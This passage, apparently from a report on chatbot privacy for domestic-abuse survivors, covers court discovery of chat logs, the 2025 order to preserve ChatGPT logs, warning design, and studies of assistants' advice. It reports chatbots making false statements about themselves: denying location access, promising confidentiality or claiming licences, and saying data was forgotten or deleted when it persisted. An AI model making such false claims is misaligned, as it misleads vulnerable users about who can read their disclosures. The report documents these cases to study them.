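None of these rulings came from a family case. Mondaq's *Your Divorce Attorney Wants You To Stop Using ChatGPT* applies *Heppner* to divorce and custody in North Carolina, and warns that any chat about a legal issue outside the attorney-client relationship could become an exhibit. Given later rulings, that overstates American law, but it is a sensible assumption for someone deciding what to type. The article also advises against pasting in a lawyer's emails, which could waive the privilege that protects them.

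If Denise were in New York and representing herself, she might be able to protect a conversation in which she prepared her custody case. That protection probably wouldn't cover her first question, about the supermarket receipts, because she wasn't preparing a case when she asked it. Her description of the night Paul took her phone would be just as hard to protect, and the court may be far more interested in it.

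### Using early doubts against a survivor

People often ask a chatbot about abuse before they have decided what to call it. Lubbe and Epstein (2025) argue in *Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy, but the Conversations Lack Privacy* that an opposing lawyer could exploit this. If a survivor asked whether something counted as assault, the lawyer could suggest that even she doubted it had happened. The lawyer could also present a fragmented first account as inconsistent with her later statement.

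Lubbe and Epstein write about sexual assault and give no case in which this happened. The tactic is still plausible, but it confuses what happened with whether it counts as abuse. Denise said Paul had taken her phone and asked whether that was abuse. Her uncertainty about whether to call it abuse doesn't make her description of the night less reliable.

If the assistant called Paul's behaviour abusive, his lawyer might also claim that it put the idea in her head. If she asked whether moving out first would affect where the children live, the lawyer might say she was planning to take them from their father. Torek warns that opponents often use digital evidence to attack a person's credibility, intent and fitness. Fitness is especially important in a custody dispute.

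The same log could help Denise. She described the incident and gave its date before any case began, which makes it harder to claim that she invented it for court. But it is still only her version of events, and several people use the chat account. Paul could deny that she wrote it, or claim that she wrote it knowing he would read it.

### The 2025 order to keep deleted chats

A survivor who fears being questioned in court about her chat logs may want to delete them all. But for several months in 2025, an unrelated lawsuit kept OpenAI from removing deleted ChatGPT conversations from its systems on the usual schedule.

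The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, alleging that they had used its articles without permission to train AI models. In January 2025, the newspaper and other news organisations asked the court to make OpenAI keep all ChatGPT output logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected to keeping everything, citing its users' wishes and many privacy laws.

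The news organisations asked again, with evidence that users were deleting a significant number of conversations. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) noted that OpenAI still had not said whether it would keep these conversations without an order. She told the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. It also covered temporary chats, which OpenAI would normally have deleted.

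OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the affected accounts as ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, along with those of most business customers who connected other software to OpenAI's models through its API. A survivor's ordinary personal account was therefore affected. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt, as were API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose prompts OpenAI never stored.

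OpenAI argued that the demand was far too broad and rested on speculation that the logs might help the plaintiffs. It also said keeping chats indefinitely would break its promises to users and the industry's privacy norms. Wang denied OpenAI's request to reconsider. On 26 June, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). He thought the court could infer that some users deleted chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

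OpenAI's continuing duty under the preservation order ended on 26 September 2025, except for accounts associated with a list of website domains that the news organisations had identified. The two sides agreed to this in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York filed on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

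OpenAI said in its 22 October update that it still held limited user data from April to September 2025. It kept this data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open, and it was not handing the data to the newspaper or anyone else at that time. An American survivor who deleted a chat that summer therefore can't assume OpenAI has erased it. Advisers should check the date of anything they read about the order, since Colorado Lawyer still described it in spring 2026 without mentioning that the duty had ended.

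A separate order in the same lawsuit required OpenAI to hand over 20 million logs. According to Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025), those logs date from December 2022 to November 2024, so they predate the preservation order. Stein approved the handover in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that OpenAI had to remove identifying details first, and that a protective order restricts how the parties can use the logs. Schliep's *OpenAI Must Produce Chat Logs, Exec Diary In Copyright MDL* (2026) reports another order in March 2026, for tens of millions of logs.

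### Was NNEDV's warning right?

On 12 June, while the preservation order was in force, NNEDV's *New OpenAI Court Order Raises Serious Concerns About AI Privacy and Safety* (2025) warned that survivors might believe their deleted and temporary chats were private, and that keeping those chats risked exposure, misuse or use against survivors in court. Torek's fuller legal analysis added that separately stored logs might be less protected from breaches.

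NNEDV was right that a lawsuit between news organisations and technology companies could override a user's choice to delete something. But the order only required OpenAI to keep the chats. It did not restore them to anyone's history, so a partner who signed in to the account still could not open them. To get them from OpenAI through a court, he would have needed a separate legal demand and a way around the Stored Communications Act. It would have been easier to ask the survivor for whatever she still had.

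A survivor who hears only that "deleted chats are kept" might decide there is no point in deleting them. That could be dangerous if her partner reads the account every evening, because deleting chats still hid them from anyone reading the account while the order was in force. Advisers should therefore explain both whether deleted chats are kept and who can see them.

### Keeping evidence without leaving it in the account

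Deleting chats can damage a survivor's case if she already expects to go to court. Blair & Kim warn that a court may treat the deletion as destroying evidence and impose sanctions, even if nobody has filed a case yet. In the third week of her log, Denise asked how a court decides where children live. An opponent could argue that she expected a case by then and should have kept everything relevant from that point.

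Colorado Lawyer advises lawyers to tell clients to export and keep relevant prompts, replies and account settings. NNEDV's technology team, the Safety Net Project, also recommends saving evidence of abuse instead of deleting it, but tells survivors to put their safety first, because an abuser who discovers that they are documenting the abuse may become more violent. Its advice concerns evidence such as threatening messages and does not specifically address chatbot logs.

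A survivor can often keep her chats as evidence without leaving them where her partner can read them, by copying them to a safe place before removing them from the account. If possible, she should first ask a lawyer, using a safer device, because some courts may not accept a copy. She should copy whole conversations with their dates, since the other side could argue that selected passages are misleading. If leaving the chats in place puts her in immediate danger, she may have to delete them before she can get advice. She should then tell her lawyer what she deleted and why.

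For new records, the Safety Net Project suggests a log of incidents with the date, time, place, any witnesses and a short description of what the abuser did. It advises recording only relevant information, because the log may become evidence or the abuser may see it. Such a log is usually more useful in court than a long chat, and it keeps what happened separate from the user's doubts about what to call it.

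Discovery can also help a survivor, because her lawyer can ask for the partner's chats. Infobae describes a Florida case in which OpenAI alerted the FBI after a ChatGPT user repeatedly mentioned plans to harm his former girlfriend. Police found that he had also been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

An advocate can help a survivor think through these choices but should not keep the evidence for her. Safety Net Project's *Survivor Considerations* warns advocates that a court could make them testify if they gather or store it, which would weaken the confidentiality they offer. It is usually better for a lawyer to hold the copy.

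## When and how an assistant should warn about who can read the chat

A survivor can best protect a conversation before she types anything, but an assistant usually has no sign of danger until she has sent her first message. Its designers have to decide which signs justify a warning, how soon to show it, and how to word it when her partner may read it too.

### Which cues justify a warning

The clearest cue for a warning is a user saying someone monitors her. Fear of discovery, a shared device and a plan to leave also matter, though a shared device means little on its own. Most families who share a tablet don't need a warning when they ask the assistant for a recipe. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, a 2026 study of shared AI accounts, describes one common arrangement in which the owner lets family or friends use the account.

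No study appears to have compared different sets of cues. The table below is a proposal, based on how partners gain access.

| What the user reveals | Example | Warn? | What to offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Her partner reads her messages or tracks her phone | Yes, at once | A safer device before she adds any detail |
| Fear of discovery | She asks whether anyone else can see the chat | Yes, at once | A direct answer, then a safer device |
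| Control of her phone | Her partner takes it or demands the code | Yes, at once | A phone he doesn't check |
| A plan to leave a partner who frightens or controls her | She asks how to move out without him knowing | Yes, at once | An advocate or helpline, reached from a safer device |
| Controlling behaviour, with no device mentioned | He checks her receipts | Yes, in a sentence | A general answer and a helpline |
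| A shared device and a sensitive question | She asks about custody on the family tablet | Yes, in a sentence | A separate account, or a new temporary chat |
| A shared device alone | She asks for a recipe on the family tablet | No | Nothing extra |
| Housing or separation, with no sign of fear | She asks about rents | Usually not | An answer that doesn't require personal details |

Denise's four weeks of questions show why the threshold for warning should be low. Her first question doesn't mention a device, but a husband who checks receipts may well check a tablet too. A one-sentence warning at that point would have come three weeks before she typed her maximum rent. Her question about flats reveals the most about her plans, but in a new chat it would look like an ordinary question about renting.

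ChatGPT might use its memory to connect the flats to her earlier questions. If it gives a warning, it should not cite those questions as the reason, because that would put her disclosures back on the screen. On a shared account, Paul could be the one asking about rents.

The assistant should base the warning on who might have access to the chat, and should not wait until it has decided that the relationship is abusive. Assistants often fail to recognise abuse when a user describes it indirectly, according to a review of 40 papers (Marcantonio, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) summarised in *Can Chatbots Help Prevent Intimate Partner Violence?* (Mendelson, 2026).

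The language of the conversation can also affect whether an assistant recognizes abuse. In *Same violence, different answer*, Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) tested seven systems in nine languages in late June 2026 and collected 3,528 responses. In their scenario, a woman whose partner wants to track her location asks for help writing him an apology letter that accepts all the blame. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to write the letter in every language. The other five systems declined outright in 70% of English responses but only 20% of Chinese ones.

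In English, those five systems named the tracking as control in 54% to 64% of responses, depending on the reason the partner gave for it. If they had warned only after naming control, more than a third of these conversations would have had no warning. The tracking itself was reason enough to warn, because a partner who insists on knowing where she is may also insist on seeing her phone. Chang and colleagues scored whether a response named the control, challenged her self-blame and affirmed her right to privacy, but not whether it told her who might read the chat.

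### The disclosure comes before the warning

When Denise sends a message in an ordinary chat, ChatGPT adds it to the account's history before it replies. By the time she reads a warning, Paul may already be able to open her message on his phone, so the warning can only protect what she types next.

The warning should therefore come at the start of the first reply after a cue, before any advice. The assistant should also avoid asking for more detail at that point. A question like "Can you tell me what else he has done?", even if it sounds caring, encourages the user to add to the log before she has had a chance to think about who can read it.

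The warning should cover the message she has already sent. If the assistant only tells her to be careful what she shares from now on, she may assume that her first question is safe. The assistant can tell her that earlier messages may be visible too, but it should not tell her to delete them immediately, because deleting them could alert Paul or destroy evidence.

In ChatGPT, a user has to choose a temporary chat before the conversation begins, so an assistant that suggests one halfway through should explain that she needs to open a new chat and that the old conversation will remain in the history. Only a notice outside the conversation, such as one on the opening screen, could reach her before her first message.

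The warning also becomes part of the log. If Paul read "Your husband may be monitoring this chat", he would see that she had given the assistant reason to suspect him. The assistant can avoid adding a new accusation by saying "Anyone who uses this device or account may be able to read this chat", which is true in any household. Paul could still read her question above the warning.

One warning per conversation is usually enough. The assistant should return to the subject if the user reveals something that changes the risk, such as that her partner has just asked for her passcode. Repeating the warning under every reply would make the log more conspicuous, and she would learn to skip it.

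An assistant could ask a user whether she is worried about monitoring, as NNEDV advises advocates to do, but it shouldn't require an answer before helping. She may have only a few minutes, her answer would be added to the chat log, and the assistant can't check who typed it.

### What tests of current assistants have found

The most detailed expert evaluation of chatbots' advice on technology-facilitated abuse is *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, February 2026). It tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and the specialist chatbots Ruth and Aimee on 193 questions selected from research papers, Reddit and Quora.

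Some of the questions appeared to come from abusers, so the researchers analysed those separately. They rated 268 responses to the remaining questions: 139 from GPT-4o and 43 from each of the other three. They judged accuracy, completeness and safety against advice from organisations such as NNEDV. Of the responses, 86% fell short on at least one of these criteria. The share rated unsafe ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee.

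The paper's introduction also reports that 81% of responses were ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete and that 60% lacked critical safety warnings, which can make the results look inconsistent. The 86% figure covers all three criteria, so it should also include responses that failed only on safety. The 60% figure is probably the unsafe share across all four systems, since it falls between 54% and 74%. Prakash and colleagues don't explain how the figures relate.

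They also counted recurring omissions:

- Eighty responses lacked a warning that making changes could lead the abuser to escalate.
- Nineteen failed to recommend using a safer device to secure accounts.
- Sixteen lacked a warning about the risks of dealing with shared accounts and devices.
- Twenty-seven failed to mention removing or monitoring search results. This concerned search-engine listings in cases of intimate images or published personal details, so it says nothing about browser history.

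GPT-4o accounted for 48 of the 80 missing escalation warnings, but the researchers examined more than three times as many responses from it as from any other system. The paper doesn't report how many responses each warning was relevant to, so the low count for shared accounts doesn't show that the systems handled them well.

These results are weak evidence about whether an assistant will warn a survivor unprompted. The researchers told GPT-4o and Claude that the user was a victim of partner abuse who wanted solutions that prioritised her safety. They told Aimee and Ruth that the user was currently safe. They also told Ruth that the user was on a secure device nobody could monitor, which made a suggestion to use a safer device less necessary. Most of the missing warnings were also about the consequences of following the advice, such as changing a password, rather than about who could read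 the conversation.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 are now old models, so their error rates shouldn't be used to describe current assistants, but the types of mistake they made are still useful to look for. For example, 11 responses included advice to change passwords on shared accounts, where the abuser may control both the account and the devices.

The researchers then surveyed 114 people who had experienced technology-facilitated abuse. Each rated five responses on how confident they would feel following the advice and how difficult it would be. Participants felt at least somewhat confident about more than 87% of Aimee's responses, even though the experts had most often rated Aimee unsafe. Participants' ratings didn't differ significantly between responses the experts considered perfect and the rest, though the experts considered only 22 perfect, so a survivor may have no way of noticing that a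 warning is missing.

Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, tested chatbots under conditions closer to ordinary use. In September 2025, they put 50 questions to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Ruth and HopeChat, another chatbot for survivors. They used the free public websites with default settings and started a new session for each question. The questions came from posts on a Reddit forum about stalking, so some may not have involved a partner.

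Of the 250 responses, 19.6% contained damaging guidance, meaning advice that could increase danger, destroy evidence, alert an abuser or interfere with safety planning. For instance, Claude, GPT-5 and Ruth suggested unblocking an abusive Facebook contact to recover old messages, but did not address the risk of renewed contact. The researchers also found damaging guidance in 17.3% of the relevant web pages they checked, so using a search engine would not have avoided the problem.

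Every system gave some advice that failed to account for escalation. Ruth did so most often, in 44% of its responses. HopeChat appeared to give unsafe advice less often partly because it avoided specific technical guidance. The coders' initial agreement on this measure was low by one statistic and reasonable by another, so small differences between systems mean little.

The general assistants in this test were also more than a year old by October 2026. Chang and colleagues tested newer models, and their results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest that some assistants can now reliably recognise a partner's tracking in at least one scenario. None of the three studies scored whether an assistant warned, unprompted, that a partner might read the conversation, so it is unknown how often current assistants do this.

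OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, treats human safety as paramount. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes the aim as maximizing helpfulness and user freedom while using sensible defaults to reduce harm. A short warning followed by an answer fits both aims. Refusing to discuss abuse until the user changes devices would protect her from one risk but withhold the help she asked for. These principles don't specify how likely a hostile reader must be before the assistant mentions one.

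### Length and content

The warning needs only two or three sentences. A longer one can go wrong, as it did with Ruth, which Prakash and colleagues found added a standard introduction to each response. One version covered private browsing, closing the tab, the exit button, deletion of the chat and the limits of AI, and ended by inviting a donation.

Participants called responses overwhelming in 71 comments, 41 of them about Ruth. One of Ruth's replies was 692 words long. The researchers suspect that the introduction contributed, but they didn't test Ruth without it. They suggest warnings that relate directly to the user's question, but they haven't tested these either.

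A short warning has to mention the right risks, because people may rely on it instead of looking for others themselves. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) tested a panel that flagged sensitive details in people's messages. Without the panel, eight participants showed no sign of considering how to protect such information. With it, all participants became aware of the details it flagged, but only one looked for anything it had missed. Similarly, a survivor who sees a warning about browser history may assume that the account is safe. The warning's first sentence should therefore mention both the device and the account.

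After that, the assistant should offer something the survivor can do immediately. Using a friend's phone is a good first suggestion because it doesn't change her partner's access. If she can't use another device, the assistant can offer to answer in general terms, without names, dates or places. It can also explain how to open a new temporary chat and accurately describe its limits.

An assistant shouldn't ask a survivor to turn on location sharing to find a local service. Transforming Society warns that many apps wrongly assume a survivor has private access to her phone, and that perpetrators can use location features to track her. The assistant can give a national helpline number without asking her to share her location.

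Tabassum and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk steps and explaining the possible consequences before suggesting anything irreversible or visible to an abuser. The first warning should therefore not suggest changing a password, which is visible to an abuser, or deleting a conversation, which may be irreversible.

### Two replies to Denise

In the second week, Denise describes the night Paul took her phone, gives the date and asks whether it counts as abuse. A poor reply might read:

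> I'm so sorry. Your husband is abusing you, and he is probably monitoring your phone as well. Change your passwords tonight and turn off location sharing. This chat is private, so you can tell me anything. What else has he done, and do you have somewhere to go?

A better one would be:

> Anyone who uses this device or account may be able to read this chat, including what you've already written. If that could cause problems for you, it would be safer to switch to a phone nobody else checks, such as a friend's, before adding more. You don't have to delete or change anything now. Taking a partner's phone to punish them or cut them off from other people is controlling behaviour, and it can be abuse even if nobody is physically hurt. The National Domestic Abuse Helpline is free and open day and night, and you can talk it through with them without having decided what to do. If you'd rather carry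 on here, I can answer general questions without names, dates or places.

In the poor reply, the assistant promises privacy on an account that Paul opened and reads. Denise might believe it and describe her plans. In the better reply, the assistant starts by telling her who can see the chat, including the message she has just sent.

The poor reply also includes a guess that Paul is monitoring her phone. If he reads it, he will learn that she has been discussing him and may think she accused him of spying. The better reply gives the same warning without mentioning him.

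Changing the password or turning off location sharing could alert and provoke Paul, and neither would remove the conversation from his phone. In the better reply, the assistant tells Denise she can leave everything as it is while she gets advice.

The poor reply ends with questions about the history of the abuse and where she could go, which are probably the details Paul would most like to find. The better reply doesn't ask her for anything but leaves her free to continue.

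Both replies answer Denise's question. The poor one judges her marriage from a single incident, while the better one explains what makes taking a phone controlling. The better reply still uses the word "abuse", which Paul could read. Avoiding the word would make the log slightly less provocative, but Denise's direct question is already in the log, and she should get an honest answer to it.

A real reply should include the helpline's number so that Denise doesn't have to search for it on the tablet. It can leave out temporary chats at first to keep the warning short, and the assistant can explain them if she says the tablet is her only device.

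### Objections to warning people

A warning might frighten someone who is already under strain. In the survey by Prakash and colleagues, 68 participants raised emotional concerns, and one said stress could affect their ability to think clearly. But participants also raised the fear of escalation 72 times. One expected an argument if they asked for their own phone plan while their spouse was paying the bills. Many survivors have already thought about how their partner might react, and the researchers suggest a warning could reassure them that their caution is reasonable.

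The warning should be calm, but playing down the danger can also do harm. When Tabassum and colleagues asked Claude about hidden cameras or trackers, it first suggested that feeling watched might reflect a mental-health condition, and then addressed the safety concern. A survivor whose partner tells her she imagines things could find this response worse than a direct warning.

Warnings can also seem patronising, since a survivor usually understands her partner far better than an assistant does, but she may know much less about how the assistant stores her messages. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health and found that they were often unsure or mistaken about how chatbots collected, shared and deleted their data. An assistant can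 tell a survivor who may be able to open the chat and leave her to judge what her partner would do.

A low threshold will also produce many warnings for people whose partners aren't abusive. They lose a few seconds and learn something true, which may be useful if a teenager or house guest could read their chats. A larger problem is that people stop reading warnings they see too often, which is a good reason to show only one per conversation and none for requests such as recipes. Requiring an explicit mention of abuse would be too strict. HopeChat declined questions about stalking and harassment that didn't specifically mention domestic violence.

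On a shared account, the abusive partner may see the warning. If Paul asks ChatGPT about an argument with his wife, Denise, he might be warned that other people can read the chat. He would learn little from this, because her conversations are already listed beside his, unless the warning referred to something she had said.

The most serious objection to a warning is that it could stop someone from asking when they have nowhere else to turn. The evidence for this is indirect. Most of the people Kaleva and colleagues interviewed accepted the privacy risks because they found chatbots useful, but asking about abortion worried them more. A warning might likewise be most likely to deter survivors whose questions would put them in the most danger if someone else read them.

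*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compared chatbots presented as remembering the user with ones presented as meeting them for the first time. Some people were comfortable discussing their feelings with a chatbot that treated them as a stranger, so a reminder about privacy need not end a conversation. But a warning that your husband may read the chat is very different from being told that the chatbot will forget you, and people may respond to it differently.

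Nobody appears to have measured how many survivors stop typing after a warning, or how many of those find help elsewhere. Stopping may be safer for Denise if she can call the helpline from another parent's phone that afternoon. If she can't, a warning that only sends her elsewhere could leave her with no help. The assistant should therefore answer the question she has already asked in the same reply as the warning.

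## Whether assistants describe their own storage correctly

A survivor who has just learned that other people may be able to read her chat may ask ChatGPT "Can my husband see this?" or "If I delete this, is it gone?" She will get a fluent answer that she can't quickly check. The answer may be wrong, because the language model that writes it is only one part of the product and has little information about the rest.

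### Why a model can be wrong about its own product

A language model learns from a large amount of text and doesn't change after training. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that products may add separate storage around the model. The model writes each reply from what it learned in training and whatever text the product sends it: the company's standing instructions (the *system prompt*), the conversation so far, and any memories the product has looked up. That text doesn't normally show which settings the user has chosen, which other devices are signed in, or when the provider will erase its own copy. The model can't check these things unless it has a tool for doing so.

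A different part of the product may also control what is remembered. When OpenAI announced its 2026 memory system, it described a background process called "dreaming" that builds ChatGPT's memory from many conversations. The model that answers Denise may therefore lack the information to tell her what this process will later keep from her chat.

When a model lacks information about itself, it may answer with what is usually true of AI assistants. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, to predict their own behaviour in nine sets of tests. One set measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The average correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24,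 but the correlation was about the same (0.28) when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. They also understated harmful behaviour more when asked about themselves.

Blandfort and Pawar studied behaviour rather than storage. If the same pattern holds for storage, an assistant with a memory might tell Denise that it doesn't remember past chats, because that was true of most chatbots a few years ago.

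A company's instructions can also contribute to a false answer. In April 2023, a developer got Snapchat's My AI chatbot to reveal its system prompt, which included the user's city and an instruction not to mention the location unless it was particularly relevant. When he asked whether it knew where he was, it said it had no access to that information. *Snap's 'My AI' chatbot tells users it doesn't know their location* (Kahn and Robison, 2023) reported that it told another user the same thing and then named the nearest McDonald's. The quoted instruction didn't tell the chatbot to deny having the location, so the denial may have come from the model's general behavior. Within days, Snap announced in *An Explainer* (2023) that it had updated My AI to clarify when it is aware of a user's location.

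No study appears to have measured how often assistants correctly answer questions about their own data retention. The evidence comes from documented cases and from research on related problems, such as what assistants store and whether deletion works.

### How a correct answer about temporary chats became wrong

According to OpenAI's help page in early 2026, a temporary chat did not use previous conversations or memories but still followed the user's custom instructions. On 27 August 2026, OpenAI gave users a choice between a personalised and an unpersonalised temporary chat, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT*. OpenAI's release notes listed the choice for the Plus, Pro and Business plans, but Notebookcheck found the new menu on a free account in Germany two days later.

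An assistant that had learned only from the earlier page would now make several mistakes:

- It would say that a temporary chat can't use existing memories. That is now true only of an unpersonalised one.
- It would say that the chat won't appear in the history. Users can now save it there.
- It would say that custom instructions still apply. An unpersonalised chat now ignores them.

The mistake about memories is the most dangerous for Denise, because a personalised chat could mention the flat while Paul is beside her. The mistake about custom instructions is less serious, but it could discourage her from using an unpersonalised chat if Paul has written instructions for the shared account.

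Even an assistant with information about the new menu could get the default wrong. Notebookcheck reported in August that temporary chats started unpersonalised unless the user changed the setting. On its later help page, OpenAI tells users to choose before the first message but doesn't state a default. The assistant should therefore tell Denise to check which option is selected before she types anything.

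Giving the model OpenAI's help pages would not fully solve the problem, because the pages can disagree. OpenAI's *Temporary Chats on the ChatGPT macOS app*, updated around the time of the change, still described a "blank slate" with no memories. The same page described the app as available to only a small portion of users, so much of the text probably dated from an earlier launch. Other companies' rules are scattered too. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined six American chatbot developers and found that all of them govern chat data through several documents besides their main privacy policy.

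Human support staff can have the same problem. In *Restore “Reference Chat History” Toggle When Using Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user complained that the setting was missing from the Android, computer and web versions of ChatGPT. The user said that OpenAI support insisted it was still available, and later called its absence an apparent issue. Nobody has verified this, and another user suspected that an automated system wrote the reply. But the complaint is plausible, since memory controls differ between ChatGPT accounts.

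Users' knowledge also goes out of date. Several people interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) had chosen Claude over ChatGPT because Anthropic said at the time that it would not link data across sessions. Claude's memory is now on by default for personal plans. A survivor who chose an assistant for its earlier data policy may not think to ask whether the policy has changed.

### "This is private" and "Nobody else can see this"

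Even if the company keeps a chat private, someone in the user's home may be able to open it. An assistant should therefore avoid calling a chat "private" and say who may be able to open it.

The best-documented false promises of privacy came from chatbots posing as therapists. In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* asked US regulators to investigate Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, which let users create and share chatbot characters. The complaint, also signed by 21 other organisations, went to the Federal Trade Commission and to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of all 50 states.

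A Meta character called "Therapyy" told testers that their conversation was completely confidential, complied with health-privacy law and was "never shared with anyone, not even family or friends". A Character.AI therapist character promised confidentiality unless a court demanded the information. Yet Meta's policies let it use chats for advertising and share them with third parties, and Character.AI's privacy policy let it use chats for training and marketing.

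The complaint concerns what the companies could do with the chats, but for a survivor whose partner checks her phone, it matters more that the partner could find signs of them without opening one. Character.AI sent the testers emails with the subject line "Therapy bot sent you a message" and part of the bot's message in the preview. It was still sending emails promoting therapist characters 18 days after the testers stopped using the service. Meta's service showed conversations with the characters beside messages from friends and family.

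The complaint quotes only a few conversations, so it doesn't show how often chatbots made these promises. The groups also included a conversation in which ChatGPT claimed neither a licence nor confidentiality. The products may have changed since, but the cases still show why giving a model a role is risky, because a model playing a therapist may say what a therapist would say, including a promise it can't keep. When the testers created a character and described it as unlicensed, it still claimed to have a licence.

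False promises of privacy are particularly harmful because people share more when a conversation feels private. Partly for this reason, participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* often told chatbots things they would not tell another person.

It is unsafe for an assistant to say "Nobody else can see this", even when the provider's privacy rules are strict, because the model has no basis for saying whether Paul can read the chat or is reading it.

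### "I don't remember past chats"

An assistant that denies having a memory may lead a survivor to stop checking what it has kept. If Denise believes that each chat starts afresh, she has no reason to open the memory settings, and the line about a two-bedroom flat stays where Paul can find it.

Asking "What do you remember about me?" is not a reliable way to find out what an assistant has stored, either. OpenAI suggests the question to users, but also says that the memory summary may leave out details and sources. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) measured how much such answers omit. In June and July 2026, the researchers created free accounts on five assistants for two invented people, each with about 83 personal facts, such as health conditions and family details. In one set of tests, they introduced the facts in ordinary conversations without asking the assistants to remember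 them.

The researchers then deleted the chats but left memory on. They checked the memory settings, asked the general question, and asked about each fact separately. The table gives the share of facts they found for the four assistants covered in earlier sections. It omits the fifth assistant they tested, a companion chatbot called Replika.

| Assistant | Shown in the memory settings | Given in answer to the general question | Found by any of these checks |
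|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 31% | 81% |
| Gemini | 0% | 17% | 34% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18% | 40% |
| Claude | 25% | 6% | 31% |

ChatGPT's answer about what it had stored left out more than half of the facts. Claude's settings were much more complete than its answer, showing 21 of the 26 stored facts compared with five. The settings for Gemini and Copilot showed none of the facts, so an empty list there did not mean that nothing was stored. Copilot also said it did not have one user's date of birth, then gave it when the request was worded differently.

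These results cover only free accounts and two invented people, and some products, such as Copilot, have since changed. The main finding is still hard to dismiss, because the researchers chose unusual facts that an assistant was unlikely to guess correctly.

Users have noticed the problem without running tests. In the forum post *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a user called Deltarune complained that the summary made it harder to see exactly what ChatGPT remembered. Someone signing as "Mark G." acknowledged in a reply that the current experience seemed to be causing confusion about what gets remembered.

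### "I have deleted that"

A model can write "I've forgotten that" when nothing has been deleted, because writing a sentence and erasing a record are separate operations. In one example from Ohrimenko (2026), *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, a user tells ChatGPT a fact and asks it to forget the fact, which reappears in the next exchange. In another, the user removes a fact from Copilot's saved memories and asks Copilot to forget it. Copilot replies that it won't retain the information, but later refers to it because the original chat is still in the history. These worked examples show that the failure can happen, but not how often it does. Ohrimenko informed the companies, which acknowledged her reports.

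Deleting the original message may not be enough either. A model works partly from earlier messages when it writes a reply, so the reply may repeat or hint at their contents. Later replies can then take the information from that reply, even if the original message is no longer included. Suppose Denise gives her maximum rent and Gemini suggests three neighbourhoods she could afford. If she deletes only her own message, the suggestions still give a good idea of her budget.

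Ohrimenko therefore proposes deleting a message together with every reply that used it, directly or through other replies. Her prototype records these connections, which is more reliable than searching for matching words but may delete more than the user expects. A survivor who wanted to remove one detail could lose the assistant's later replies about an incident, which she might need as evidence. She should see what will be deleted before she agrees.

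Memory systems create further copies. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that a request to forget only changes what the system retrieves unless it reaches every derived copy. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) found that version 2.2.1 of mem0, software that developers use to give assistants a memory, writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table. The paper doesn't show that ChatGPT or its main competitors do the same, but its finding shows how a system could truthfully report that it had removed a memory while still storing its text.

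*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested what information survives deletion by comparing an assistant that had received a secret, which the researchers then deleted, with an otherwise identical one that had never received it. In the main test, which used the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single question recovered the secret from the first assistant in about two-thirds of cases. The second assistant never produced it, so the information must have survived the deletion.

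Jarin and colleagues tested commercial assistants for the same problem. They deleted both the chats and the memories, waited 48 hours, and asked about the facts again in several ways. On average, ChatGPT still revealed the fact in 17.8% of its answers, Copilot in 10.4%, Gemini in 3.7% and Claude in 2.1%. The facts ChatGPT revealed included a user's move to live with a partner and experiences of harassment. Two days may have been too short for every deletion to take effect, but an assistant that promises immediate and complete removal is still claiming too much.

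A false confirmation could hurt Denise in two ways. She might believe the conversation about the flat had been deleted while Paul could still open it on his phone. If the case later reached court, she might also tell her lawyer she had deleted something that was still in the account.

### What a correct answer contains

A good answer separates what the assistant can state about the product from what depends on the user's settings. It also tells her where to check and what will remain after she deletes something. If Denise asks in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation whether deleting the chat will get rid of it, the assistant could reply:

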